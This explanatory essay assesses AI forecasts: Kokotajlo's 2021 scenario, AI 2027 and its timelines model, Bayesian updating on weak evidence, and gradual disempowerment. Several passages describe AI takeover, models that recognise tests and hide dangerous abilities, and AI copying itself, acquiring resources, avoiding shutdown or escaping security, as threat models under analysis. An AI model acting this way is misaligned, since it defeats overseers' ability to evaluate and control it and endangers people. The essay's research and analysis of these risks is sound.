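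Keynes thought that once people had met their needs comfortably, they would take further gains as free time. If income has risen fourfold while hours fell from 45 to 32, output per hour has risen about 5.6 times. Someone could therefore work 15 hours a week and still earn nearly twice the 1930 income, but hardly anyone does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says this is because people's preferences never shifted towards leisure. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* instead attributes it to the well-off taking most of the productivity gains after the 1980s, when hours stopped falling. That could explain why ordinary workers still work long weeks, but not why so many highly paid lawyers and managers do.

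Growth figures can't show which explanation is right, or whether Keynes's own idea was ever plausible. In 2000, someone who checked only his growth forecast would have said the essay was on course.

### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He wrote it one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, and expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

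| Prediction and its year | What happened |
|---|---|
| The biggest models earn back their training costs within about a year (2023) | Correct |
| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls (2024) | The US restricted exports in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage (2024) | Factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal (2025) | It did so in 2022, against people who didn't know they were playing a machine |
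| Useful AI assistants arrive (2026) | Correct |
| Propaganda and censorship by AI split the internet into separate political territories (2026) | Nothing close to this |
| AI has not accelerated world economic growth (2026) | Apparently correct |

Several people have scored the essay. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by a blogger called Jonny, graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The rows of his table show 19 completely right, nine partly right or ambiguous, and seven wrong, though his printed totals differ. The share completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. He thought the technical claims did better than those about society. But he spent only about an hour on this and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several scores after talking to Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author on *AI 2027*.

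In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed the propaganda, the export controls and Diplomacy as exceptions. Alexander was on the *AI 2027* team by then. Collier's assessment in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) is more useful because she calls herself a sensible moderate by instinct. She found Kokotajlo's essay frighteningly accurate, but pressed him on what he had missed. Jonny thought one of its most impressive predictions was that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models, whereas Collier says companies did train some bigger ones.

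Kokotajlo told Collier that his forecast about propaganda was basically wrong, although he isn't sure why. He had assumed that technology companies would keep moderating political speech and that conservatives would leave to build their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter and many companies stopped taking sides. The technology for such propaganda probably exists, so his mistake was in predicting how people and companies would use it.

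Kokotajlo's forecast about assistants is harder to judge, because he got the event and the date right but the cause wrong. He expected companies to create agents by training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy. As he told Collier, they instead trained the models on maths, coding and web research problems. In his story, useful agents arrived a year after a Diplomacy-playing AI. The real Diplomacy-playing AI appeared three years ahead of his schedule, and useful agents did not follow a year later. Someone who scored only whether assistants had arrived by 2026 would miss his mistake about the cause.

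The chip shortage is similar. The essay describes a new shortage in 2026, after factories briefly catch up with demand. Collier says the old shortage got worse instead. A reader who checked only the 2026 entry would find a shortage there and might miss that Kokotajlo wrongly predicted how it would come about.

There is also a selection effect, since people still read this essay partly because it did well. A 2021 scenario that failed would not be the subject of interviews in 2026. Kokotajlo proposed a good test at the time, challenging any critic to produce an equally detailed scenario from 2021 that turned out more accurate. Few people wrote anything comparable, which makes luck a weaker explanation for his success. If 50 people had, the best scenario would look impressive even if all of them had been guessing.

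### What AI 2027 predicted

In *AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. By March 2027, the leading American company has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Coding agents speed up AI research, which produces better AI, and AI passes the human level in mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten dates superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to early 2028.

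Governments speed this up. The US government brings the AI companies into an arrangement like defence contracting, China steals the leading model, and both countries neglect safety to stay ahead. AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. If it has aims of its own, it could turn on people as early as 2030, once it no longer needs them. If it has no such aims, a small group of technology executives and American officials ends up with most of the power.

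The scenario also includes financial milestones. OpenAI, or a company like it, has annualized revenue of $18 billion in late 2025. In 2026 the leading company reaches annualized revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion.

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, when the team considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though not its median. Lifland told AXRP that the story's timeline roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman coder was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile case for speed, meaning there was about a one in five chance that events would move at least that fast.

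In the story, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. The average pace multiplier would be about 0.6 if the coder arrived in the middle of Kokotajlo's median year, 38 months after publication, and about 0.37 if it arrived in the middle of Lifland's.

### The authors' grades for 2025

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

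| Measure | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. Under the scenario, its valuation should have reached $500 billion in about two months, but it took six, which gives a pace multiplier of roughly a third. The best score on the coding test started at 72 percent and rose by 2.5 points, compared with 13 points in the scenario, or about a fifth of the predicted pace.

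The research speed-up, which matters most to the story, is also behind schedule. *AI 2027* has AI making software research at AI companies 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Its authors now think they overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and their estimate of the speed-up at the end of that year is about the level at which the scenario began. The evidence is poor. In a randomised trial by METR, open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. When Anthropic later surveyed its own technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if the staff were right, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

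The scenario's grade on METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, depends on which of two forecast curves one uses. The scenario's team meant to publish a curve on which each doubling of the horizon took 15 percent less time than the last. By mistake, the code applied the 15 percent reduction to doublings of the horizon's logarithm. Doubling a number's logarithm squares the number, so 4 becomes 16 and then 256 instead of 8 and then 16. The faulty curve rose too quickly in 2025 but reached a similar level to the intended one by early 2027.

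Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve predicted, and 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the AI Futures Project's model that produces a superhuman coder in March 2027. The team thinks its newer model would have given a figure between the two. Because the team found the mistake after most of the 2025 results were in, readers should probably use the whole range.

### Moving the dates

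To update the scenario, the authors divide the time it predicted by the pace multiplier:

actual time = predicted time ÷ pace multiplier.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takeoff runs from about the start to the end of 2027, or from 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, so takeoff would begin in December 2027 and end in July 2029. This matches the authors' range of late 2027 to mid-2029. Takeoff would last about 18 months instead of 12.

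The multiplier of 0.65 is an average across categories of predictions. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors prefer 0.65 because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do with it. That is reasonable, but other weights are defensible too.

| Pace multiplier | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
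|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (lowest average of categories) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 0.65 | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 0.75 (mean of single predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 (median of single predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The authors don't treat any of these ranges as a final forecast. They expect growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow, which moves their range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their own median forecasts were later still. In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029, with a takeoff of about one year, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s, with a takeoff of about two years.

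The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. With an automated coder, an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. Kokotajlo's date has gone from 2027 to 2028, then to 2029 and back to 2028, although the milestone has changed slightly.

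No full grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2026 seems to have appeared yet. Its authors planned to track revenue, valuation and the research speed-up, for which the scenario gives clear figures, as well as the time horizon, which will be harder to judge. If progress keeps pace with the scenario, their original model implies that by the end of 2026 AI will complete tasks that take people about three working weeks, with an 80 percent success rate. In their newer model, the figure is about a year, roughly 17 times as long. METR's tests became unreliable at 16 hours, so they may not be able to show whether AI has reached either length.

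### What the pace multiplier can hide

Forecasters can defend almost any timetable by rescaling it this way. If the multiplier had been 0.1, the authors could have moved the start of takeoff to October 2042 and kept the rest of the story. They tell forecasters to check first whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but give no rule for deciding when that has happened.

If a single underlying speed controlled everything in the scenario, the separate multipliers should all be close to 0.65. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted, but valuation moved at about a third of the predicted pace and the coding test score at about a fifth. Some of that spread is noise, particularly for the test score, which covers only a few months. But the spread is too large to support the assumption that all the later events will slip by the same proportion.

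An average can also hide a failure in the step that matters. Suppose nine of a scenario's ten predictions are exactly on pace, but AI speeds up research at only a tenth of the predicted rate. The average multiplier is 0.91, which would delay takeoff by about two months, even though the research speed-up is what is supposed to cause takeoff. Revenue growing ahead of schedule while the research speed-up lags is a mild version of this, since AI companies could earn a lot from customers without getting much better at inventing AI.

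The lead between companies is smaller than in *AI 2027*, and a slower version of the scenario would still get this wrong. In the scenario, one company is far enough ahead of its American rivals that its choices, and the government's choices about it, largely determine what happens. If several companies are within two months of each other, none of them can slow the race alone.

Most of the 2025 predictions also come before the disputed part of the scenario. Someone who expected AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, could also have predicted better agents, rising revenue and firms struggling to use the technology. The authors admit that one graded passage, about training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it. The prediction of AI that keeps learning from new experience is more distinctive, but a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog points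 out that the scenario dates this to early 2027. Its absence in 2025 was therefore not evidence for or against the scenario.

Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the success of his 2021 essay should make her trust *AI 2027*. He said it should give her some, but not unlimited, trust, because the earlier essay covers the steps from text predictors to chatbots to agents, while *AI 2027* covers more transitions, including an intelligence explosion. Collier found some of its events implausible, especially in the second half, which so far remains untested.

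### titotal's critique of the timelines model

*AI 2027* came with a model that estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through its code. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, objected most to a curve in the simpler of the model's two methods. It starts with a time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is

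4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

On this curve the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, which is Lifland's figure, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings. That is 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, but 37 on the accelerating curve. If AI today could only manage tasks of 15 nanoseconds, it would take more than 13 years longer at the constant rate, but only eight months longer on the accelerating curve. The date therefore depends much more on the 10 percent cut in each doubling time than on what AI can do now, and titotal found little evidence for that cut.

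Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues gave this curve about 45 percent of the weight, and they say in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* that they should have given it more. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that outdid people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. That is a good argument that growth must accelerate at some point if AI becomes that capable, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10 percent is the right rate.

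METR's data can't settle this. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to its 11 data points, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached only a few months. The authors agreed that many different lines fit the data.

They also accepted some of the more specific criticisms. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research was going about 66 percent faster than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3 to 30 percent. A bug caused most of this discrepancy, and fixing it alone delayed the median date by nine months. These changes, together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and from the team itself, moved the simpler method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027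 fell from about 55 to 30 percent.

That 27-month shift is more than twice the delay to the start of takeoff that the authors calculated from a year of real events. It also exceeds the gap between many people's forecasts. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but disagreed that the model was bad. They think people have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that a rough model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on LessWrong, likewise praises titotal's technical work but questions the conclusion about whether to use such models.

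titotal's objections concern when a superhuman coder will arrive, and none of them bears on what it would do to AI research. The corrections could move the arrival to 2029 or 2035 without making the rest of *AI 2027* any more or less likely, except where the politics or the supply of chips would be different by then.

### Scoring events, causes and dates separately

A fair scorecard would record whether each predicted event happened, whether the cause named in the scenario produced it, and how early or late it was. Kokotajlo's AI assistants would be recorded as arriving on time, but not through the cause he named. Keynes's 15-hour week didn't happen, even though the wealth that was supposed to bring it about arrived. This is stronger evidence against his mechanism than if the wealth had never come.

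Graders should leave the second entry blank when the cause hasn't yet occurred. If coding agents never become good enough to replace an engineer, we learn nothing about whether such agents would have set off an intelligence explosion. Once the cause occurs, the entry shouldn't stay blank indefinitely, so the author should state before grading begins how soon the effect ought to follow. *AI 2027* allows less than a year between a superhuman coder and superintelligence. If superhuman coders were widely used in AI research for five years without greatly accelerating it, it would be hard to argue that the scenario was wrong only about timing.

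Establishing the cause of an event takes more work than checking its date. If AI research is going twice as fast in 2029, *AI 2027* will have been right about the event but more than two years too early. To check the cause, someone would have to find out how much of the speed-up came from coding agents and how much from additional chips and staff. A company could give the agents to some research teams and withhold them from others with the same computing budget. If both groups made equally fast progress, the agents would not be the cause, and there would be little reason to expect the feedback loop that follows in the scenario.

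Graders should also apply the same list to a rival forecast from the same time, since a correct prediction that everyone made deserves little credit. At least two people should fill in the entries separately, and none of them should work with the author. Jonny and Collier couldn't agree on whether AI companies had trained substantially bigger models in 2024. That question was about an event, and they would probably disagree more often about causes.

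## What counts as evidence for a transition that has no precedent?

Forecasters usually start with how often similar events have happened. To estimate the chance of a recession next year, they can count past recessions. But as Convergence Analysis points out, nobody can count how many civilisations have safely come through a transformation by AI and how many haven't. Electricity and nuclear weapons are useful comparisons for parts of the question, but neither could do the work of the people who developed it.

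People with opposite long-term expectations often predict the same events for the next few years, so those years won't show who is right. If the most pessimistic forecasters are right, there may be nobody left to learn from the result. More information doesn't necessarily resolve the disagreement either. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk.

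### How far weak evidence can move a belief

Suppose a reader gives a 10 percent chance to a theory that AI will cause a catastrophe. If the theory is true, there is a 60 percent chance that spending on AI will rise by at least a quarter in any given year. If it is false, the chance is 50 percent. A year with such a rise is therefore 1.2 times as likely under the theory, and this number is called the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the reader's belief:

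new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 10 percent chance means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. If each year's evidence multiplies the odds by 1.2, after five years they are about 0.276, which is a probability of about 22 percent. At that rate, it would take about 12 years to reach 50 percent.

| Likelihood ratio of each year's evidence | Belief after five years, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
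| 1.2 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 46% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 96% |

Even 22 percent may be too high, because the calculation treats each year as separate evidence. If all five rises followed from one building plan that the AI companies had already agreed, the reader has made only one observation and should raise the belief only to about 12 percent. Years when spending doesn't rise also count as evidence. Each has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and lowers a 10 percent belief to about 8 percent.

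After the same five years, someone who started at 1 percent would be at 2.5 percent, and someone who started at 50 percent would be at 71 percent. Both would have updated correctly, but the gap between them would have grown from 49 percentage points to 69. Evidence this weak can't settle their disagreement, which comes mostly from their earlier beliefs about how AI could cause a catastrophe. They would probably learn more by examining the arguments for those beliefs than by waiting for another year of spending figures.

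The absence of a catastrophe so far is evidence against a theory that predicts one only if the theory implies that it could already have happened. If the theory implied a 10 percent risk in each of the last five years, the chance of getting through all five was 59 percent, and having done so should lower a 10 percent belief in the theory to about 6 percent. If it implies no danger until AI can outperform people at nearly everything, the safe years before that point are no evidence against it.

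### Normal growth before a sudden end

Yudkowsky holds a theory of this kind. In a written debate in 2021 with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, he rejected a version of his view in which growth first accelerates to 3,000 percent a year, and said he mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead". An AI that could defeat humanity would not need to wait for firms to adopt it, so the economy might look ordinary until it acted.

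Christiano expected large economic effects first, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with a recent average of about 3 percent. A few years of growth at the higher rate would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's version, but a few more at 3 percent are much weaker evidence for it, because Christiano didn't expect the boom to have started yet.

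Christiano and Yudkowsky spent a good deal of time looking for a nearer-term event they disagreed about. Christiano thought this was difficult mainly because both of them would forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. They did find one disagreement, over whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16 percent.

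AI systems have since reached that standard, as Bengio and colleagues note. The result was at least twice as likely if Yudkowsky's view of AI progress is right, so someone who gave that view a 10 percent chance should now give it about 18 percent. But this is evidence about how fast AI can improve at mathematics, and only very weak evidence about whether a highly capable AI would kill anyone.

If national statistics can't give much warning of a sudden catastrophe, the evidence has to come from AI systems themselves. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. Suppose a safe model passes a safety test 99 percent of the time, and a dangerous model passes 95 percent of the time because it recognises the test. If the initial chance that a model is dangerous is 10 percent, a pass would lower it only to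 9.6 percent, while a failure would raise it to 36 percent. A long record of passed tests is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears, particularly if every test has the same flaw.

Another useful sign would be AI greatly speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues call this the most relevant early indicator of rapid gains in capability, but AI companies can best measure it and may be reluctant to share the results. Outsiders could see normal growth figures while a few hundred people had much better evidence.

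### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Catastrophe could also be slow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might permanently lose control of their future without any AI seizing power, plotting with other AIs or even disobeying its instructions.

The argument begins with the claim that economies, cultures and governments now serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Consumers account for about 70 percent of US spending, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

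If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments will need people less. A company that insists on human managers will lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human generals may fear a rival with faster AI generals. People will then have less money to spend and less bargaining power from withholding their work. Companies and governments will also use AI to pursue whatever the system already rewards, including things that harm people. For example, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing could use AI to make its videos much harder to turn off.

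Governments might protect people from the economy, and voters might protect them from governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can just as easily spread the other way. Companies that grow rich from AI, for example, can use the money to lobby for weaker rules. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would keep people from starving, but it would leave them dependent on a government that doesn't need them.

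The evidence for this last link comes from states that live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that these states can ignore their citizens more easily because they need less tax from them. This is a useful partial precedent, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps an established democracy can survive when it no longer needs its citizens' taxes, or perhaps Norway is a poor test because it still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to run the country.

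In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide very little. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live. Ownership might not protect people from relative disempowerment. The paper cites a comparison with the English landed aristocracy, who started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But many aristocrats remained comfortable for generations, so their decline is weak evidence about whether relative disempowerment would become absolute.

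*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the argument to a simpler chain, in which people lose their jobs because of widespread use of AI and can no longer afford basic necessities. That chain is easier to test, but a generous basic income would break it. It would not undermine the wider argument, because people could be well fed and still have no say.

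Kulveit and colleagues offer no timetable of their own, but they quote one from the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He sees a 50 percent chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction, and puts most of that probability in the 2030s. If people are still firmly in charge in 2045, Critch's dates will have been wrong, but the paper's argument could still be right.

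The abrupt and gradual stories are not mutually exclusive. Zvi argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that gradual disempowerment threatens even worlds that would have survived the faster dangers. If a company built AI far more capable than people and nothing terrible happened for a year, that would be strong evidence against the abrupt story but almost none against the gradual one.

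### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026) thinks in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. In these stories, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without serious resistance. He points to the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, when rioters destroyed threshing machines. He expects displaced professionals to be better organised than either group.

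Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and opinion, and that AI surveillance and policing would make revolt harder. So the dispute is about whether resistance would be strong enough to stop the process. The historical cases give Jedlička little support on this point, because he concedes that their direct effects were often short-lived.

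He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If studios could make equally popular films without writers, a strike would give the writers no leverage. Studios still needed writers in 2023, so both theories would predict a successful strike. A better test would be whether strikes win less in occupations where AI has become a good substitute for workers than in similar occupations where it hasn't.

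Jedlička's objection about differences between countries is stronger. He thinks the European Union, with its tradition of worker protection, may absorb job losses better than the United States, while the Chinese government may keep tighter control of how AI spreads. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts a global loss of influence because countries that hold back will fall behind those that don't. Researchers can check this claim about competition. The argument would be much weaker if Europe kept people in charge of important decisions for 15 years and stayed as rich and secure as its rivals, and stronger if Europe fell behind and then dropped its rules to catch up.

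Jedlička's own theory is also hard to test. He allows that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before unrest erupts seemingly "out of the blue", so ten quiet years would fit both that story and his theory. He accepts that he has not worked out when each kind of resistance would become decisive. Until someone does, his argument is a good reason to consider more futures but doesn't help much in choosing between them.

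### Signs of gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to start measuring human influence now. They suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. Other possible signs concern culture, law and politics, including how deep people's relationships with AI become. Several of these would also change if AI were very useful but people kept their influence. The last column below gives some comparisons that could help distinguish the two cases.

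| Sign to watch | Harmless explanation | A more informative comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes more of the major decisions in companies | Owners delegate and get what they want | Whether owners can still overrule the AI without losing business |
| People create less of the popular content | Audiences enjoy what AI makes | Whether people who cut back say they are glad they did |
| Laws become more complex | AI also explains them to citizens | Whether people can still predict how a court will treat them |
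| Elections change policy less | The parties happen to agree | Whether this is worse where governments rely more on taxes from AI |

Rising pay would not be very reassuring, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages can grow for years before they collapse. Labour's share of income might give an earlier warning, but people disagree about its past. Kulveit and colleagues call the US figure remarkably stable for over a century, while Citrini says it has been falling for 50 years. If the share dropped two or three points in the 2030s, people would probably argue about how it was measured.

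The paper also leaves open how much influence people can lose before they cannot recover it. Without an estimate of that threshold, a government could watch every indicator slowly worsen and not know when it had become too late to act.

### The search for questions that divide the camps

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity that rewarded participants for persuading one another. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. The two groups' estimates did not converge after months of debate. The organisers, quoted by Convergence Analysis, call this the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the project.

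The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. In results published in 2024, the worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group changed its forecast much during the project.

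The arithmetic partly explains why. Suppose everyone agrees that an alarming discovery is ten times as likely if the worried group is right. The discovery would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.12 to 1.2 percent and the worried group's from 20 to 71 percent, moving them further apart. An equally strong reassuring discovery would lower the worried group's estimate to 2.4 percent and nearly close the gap. Raising the sceptics' estimate to 20 percent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if the worried group is right.

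The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause severe harm in that time, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Severe harm included a major fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction, and this broader definition must account for some of this. Still, many of the sceptics evidently accepted that AI could do terrible damage but not that it would do so this century, so for them the dispute was largely about timing.

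A second attempt involved the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly like earlier technologies. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and found none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk that November, describes what they agreed on.

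Both sides thought AI might match or beat the best people on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but said they would not be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. High test scores and silly mistakes are therefore poor evidence for either side. Narayanan and Kapoor think the tests are a poor measure of real jobs, and expect people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* side agrees that there is a gap between tests and real jobs but thinks it is smaller, and treats some of the tests as important evidence about when AI will automate AI research.

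Their views diverge at strong AGI, which the statement describes as AI that can learn, adapt and work with others at least as well as the best people. In late 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if companies develop and deploy it within ten years, their own view will have failed or stopped being useful. This condition is clear, but there may be little time left to act on the result once anyone can check it.

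Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for expecting a slow transition could provide an earlier test. They think developers can't build strong AGI in a laboratory because it would have to learn from experience in the real world, which takes time. A reader commenting on the statement asked whether they thought AI would need 10 examples or 10,000 to handle complicated travel bookings. Researchers could measure this for many jobs by counting how many supervised attempts each new model needs before it is as reliable as a trained person. If the number fell from 10,000 to 10 within a few years, a slow transition would look much less likely. If it stayed near 10,000 while test scores kept rising, *AI 2027* would have to explain why AI still learned so slowly.

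Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors said in Asterisk that they were working together on measures to distinguish the two futures they predict before either arrives. Even a good measure may not persuade everyone. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor could argue that booking travel is unusually easy, and the *AI 2027* authors could reply that AI needs to be good only at AI research. It would help if each side wrote down in advance how much a given result should change a neutral reader's mind.

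### Warnings that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect what companies, governments and workers do, which Sarma and colleagues count among the problems that make such forecasts hard to check. Sometimes a forecast brings about what it predicts. Jedlička gives the classic example of a sound bank that fails because its customers hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Citrini's essay may have done something similar, on a smaller scale, to the share prices of software companies.

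This can happen with jobs as well. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and students who stop investing in skills because they expect AI to make those skills useless. If too few people train as accountants, firms will have to rely more on AI accountants, even if the AI is not yet as good. A forecaster who had predicted the decline of human accountants would be right about the event but wrong about the cause. One sign of this would be falling enrolment in subjects where AI has had a lot of publicity but still performs badly.

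Another worry is that AI trained on stories about AI takeovers learns to behave like the AI in those stories. Kokotajlo told Sun on jasmi.news that developers should remove such stories from the training data, but that nobody should trust an AI whose good behaviour depended on not having read *AI 2027*.

A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of superhuman AI become strong enough to redirect its development, perhaps before such AI exists. If governments halted the largest training runs in 2027 because they feared an intelligence explosion, the absence of one in 2028 would neither support nor refute the claim that AI can rapidly improve itself, because nobody would have tested it.

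When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, any forecaster can say that precautions prevented it, even if the forecast was never any good. Suppose a forecaster warns that AI-assisted hackers will black out a large city by 2030. She gives this a 60 percent chance if power companies do nothing and 20 percent if they install a certain protection. A sceptic says 5 percent either way. Suppose a reader starts out giving the forecaster's theory a 30 percent chance of being right and the sceptic's 70 percent. If there is no blackout, the reader should lower the forecaster's 30 percent to 15 percent if the companies did nothing, but only to 27 percent if they installed the protection. The missed prediction is still weak evidence against her theory in the second case. If she had not stated the 20 percent in advance, she could now claim that the protection had made a blackout impossible, and so the lack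 of one was no evidence against her.

She should also describe beforehand what a prevented blackout would look like.

| What she states in advance | If protection prevented the blackout | If the forecast was bad |
|---|---|---|
| What the protection is, and who must install it by when | Most power companies install it in time | Few do, or they do so too late to matter |
| Which earlier steps will still happen | Hackers get in, and the protection stops them | Hardly anyone gets in |
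| What will happen to companies without it | They suffer more damage than similar companies | They do just as well |
| What will happen if it lapses | Attacks start to succeed | Nothing changes |

The comparison with unprotected companies is probably the most useful. Before 2000, programmers warned that old software would fail because it stored years as two digits, and companies and governments spent huge sums on repairs. Few serious failures followed. That could mean the repairs worked, but some countries that had prepared much less also had few problems. This suggests that some of the warnings exaggerated the danger, although those countries may have used less software, or software that others had already fixed.

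Different countries could provide a comparison of this kind for gradual disempowerment. An abrupt catastrophe that would kill everyone leaves no unprotected group to observe, so the forecaster has to rely on the earlier steps. If she claims that security measures stopped an AI from escaping, there should be records of it trying to copy itself and failing. If investigators with full access find no attempts over several years, even though the AI was capable of making them and had no reason to think anyone was watching, she should not credit the security measures with preventing the catastrophe.

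She also needs to say how much delay the excuse can justify. A two-year halt to AI development could justify moving her dates by two years, and perhaps a little more while companies rebuild their teams, but not by ten.

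## How should scenarios with uncertain dates and catastrophic endings guide decisions?

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues think governments should treat AGI the same way. Officials would choose plausible futures that would matter a great deal and catch the government unprepared, including some in which AGI arrives soon, and plan for each one.

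The comparison with defence planning is a good argument for writing plans, which costs little, but a weaker one for spending money. A defence ministry already has ships and troops to put in its plan, but a labour ministry may have no system for topping up the pay of a million people who have taken worse jobs, and would then have to decide whether to build one.

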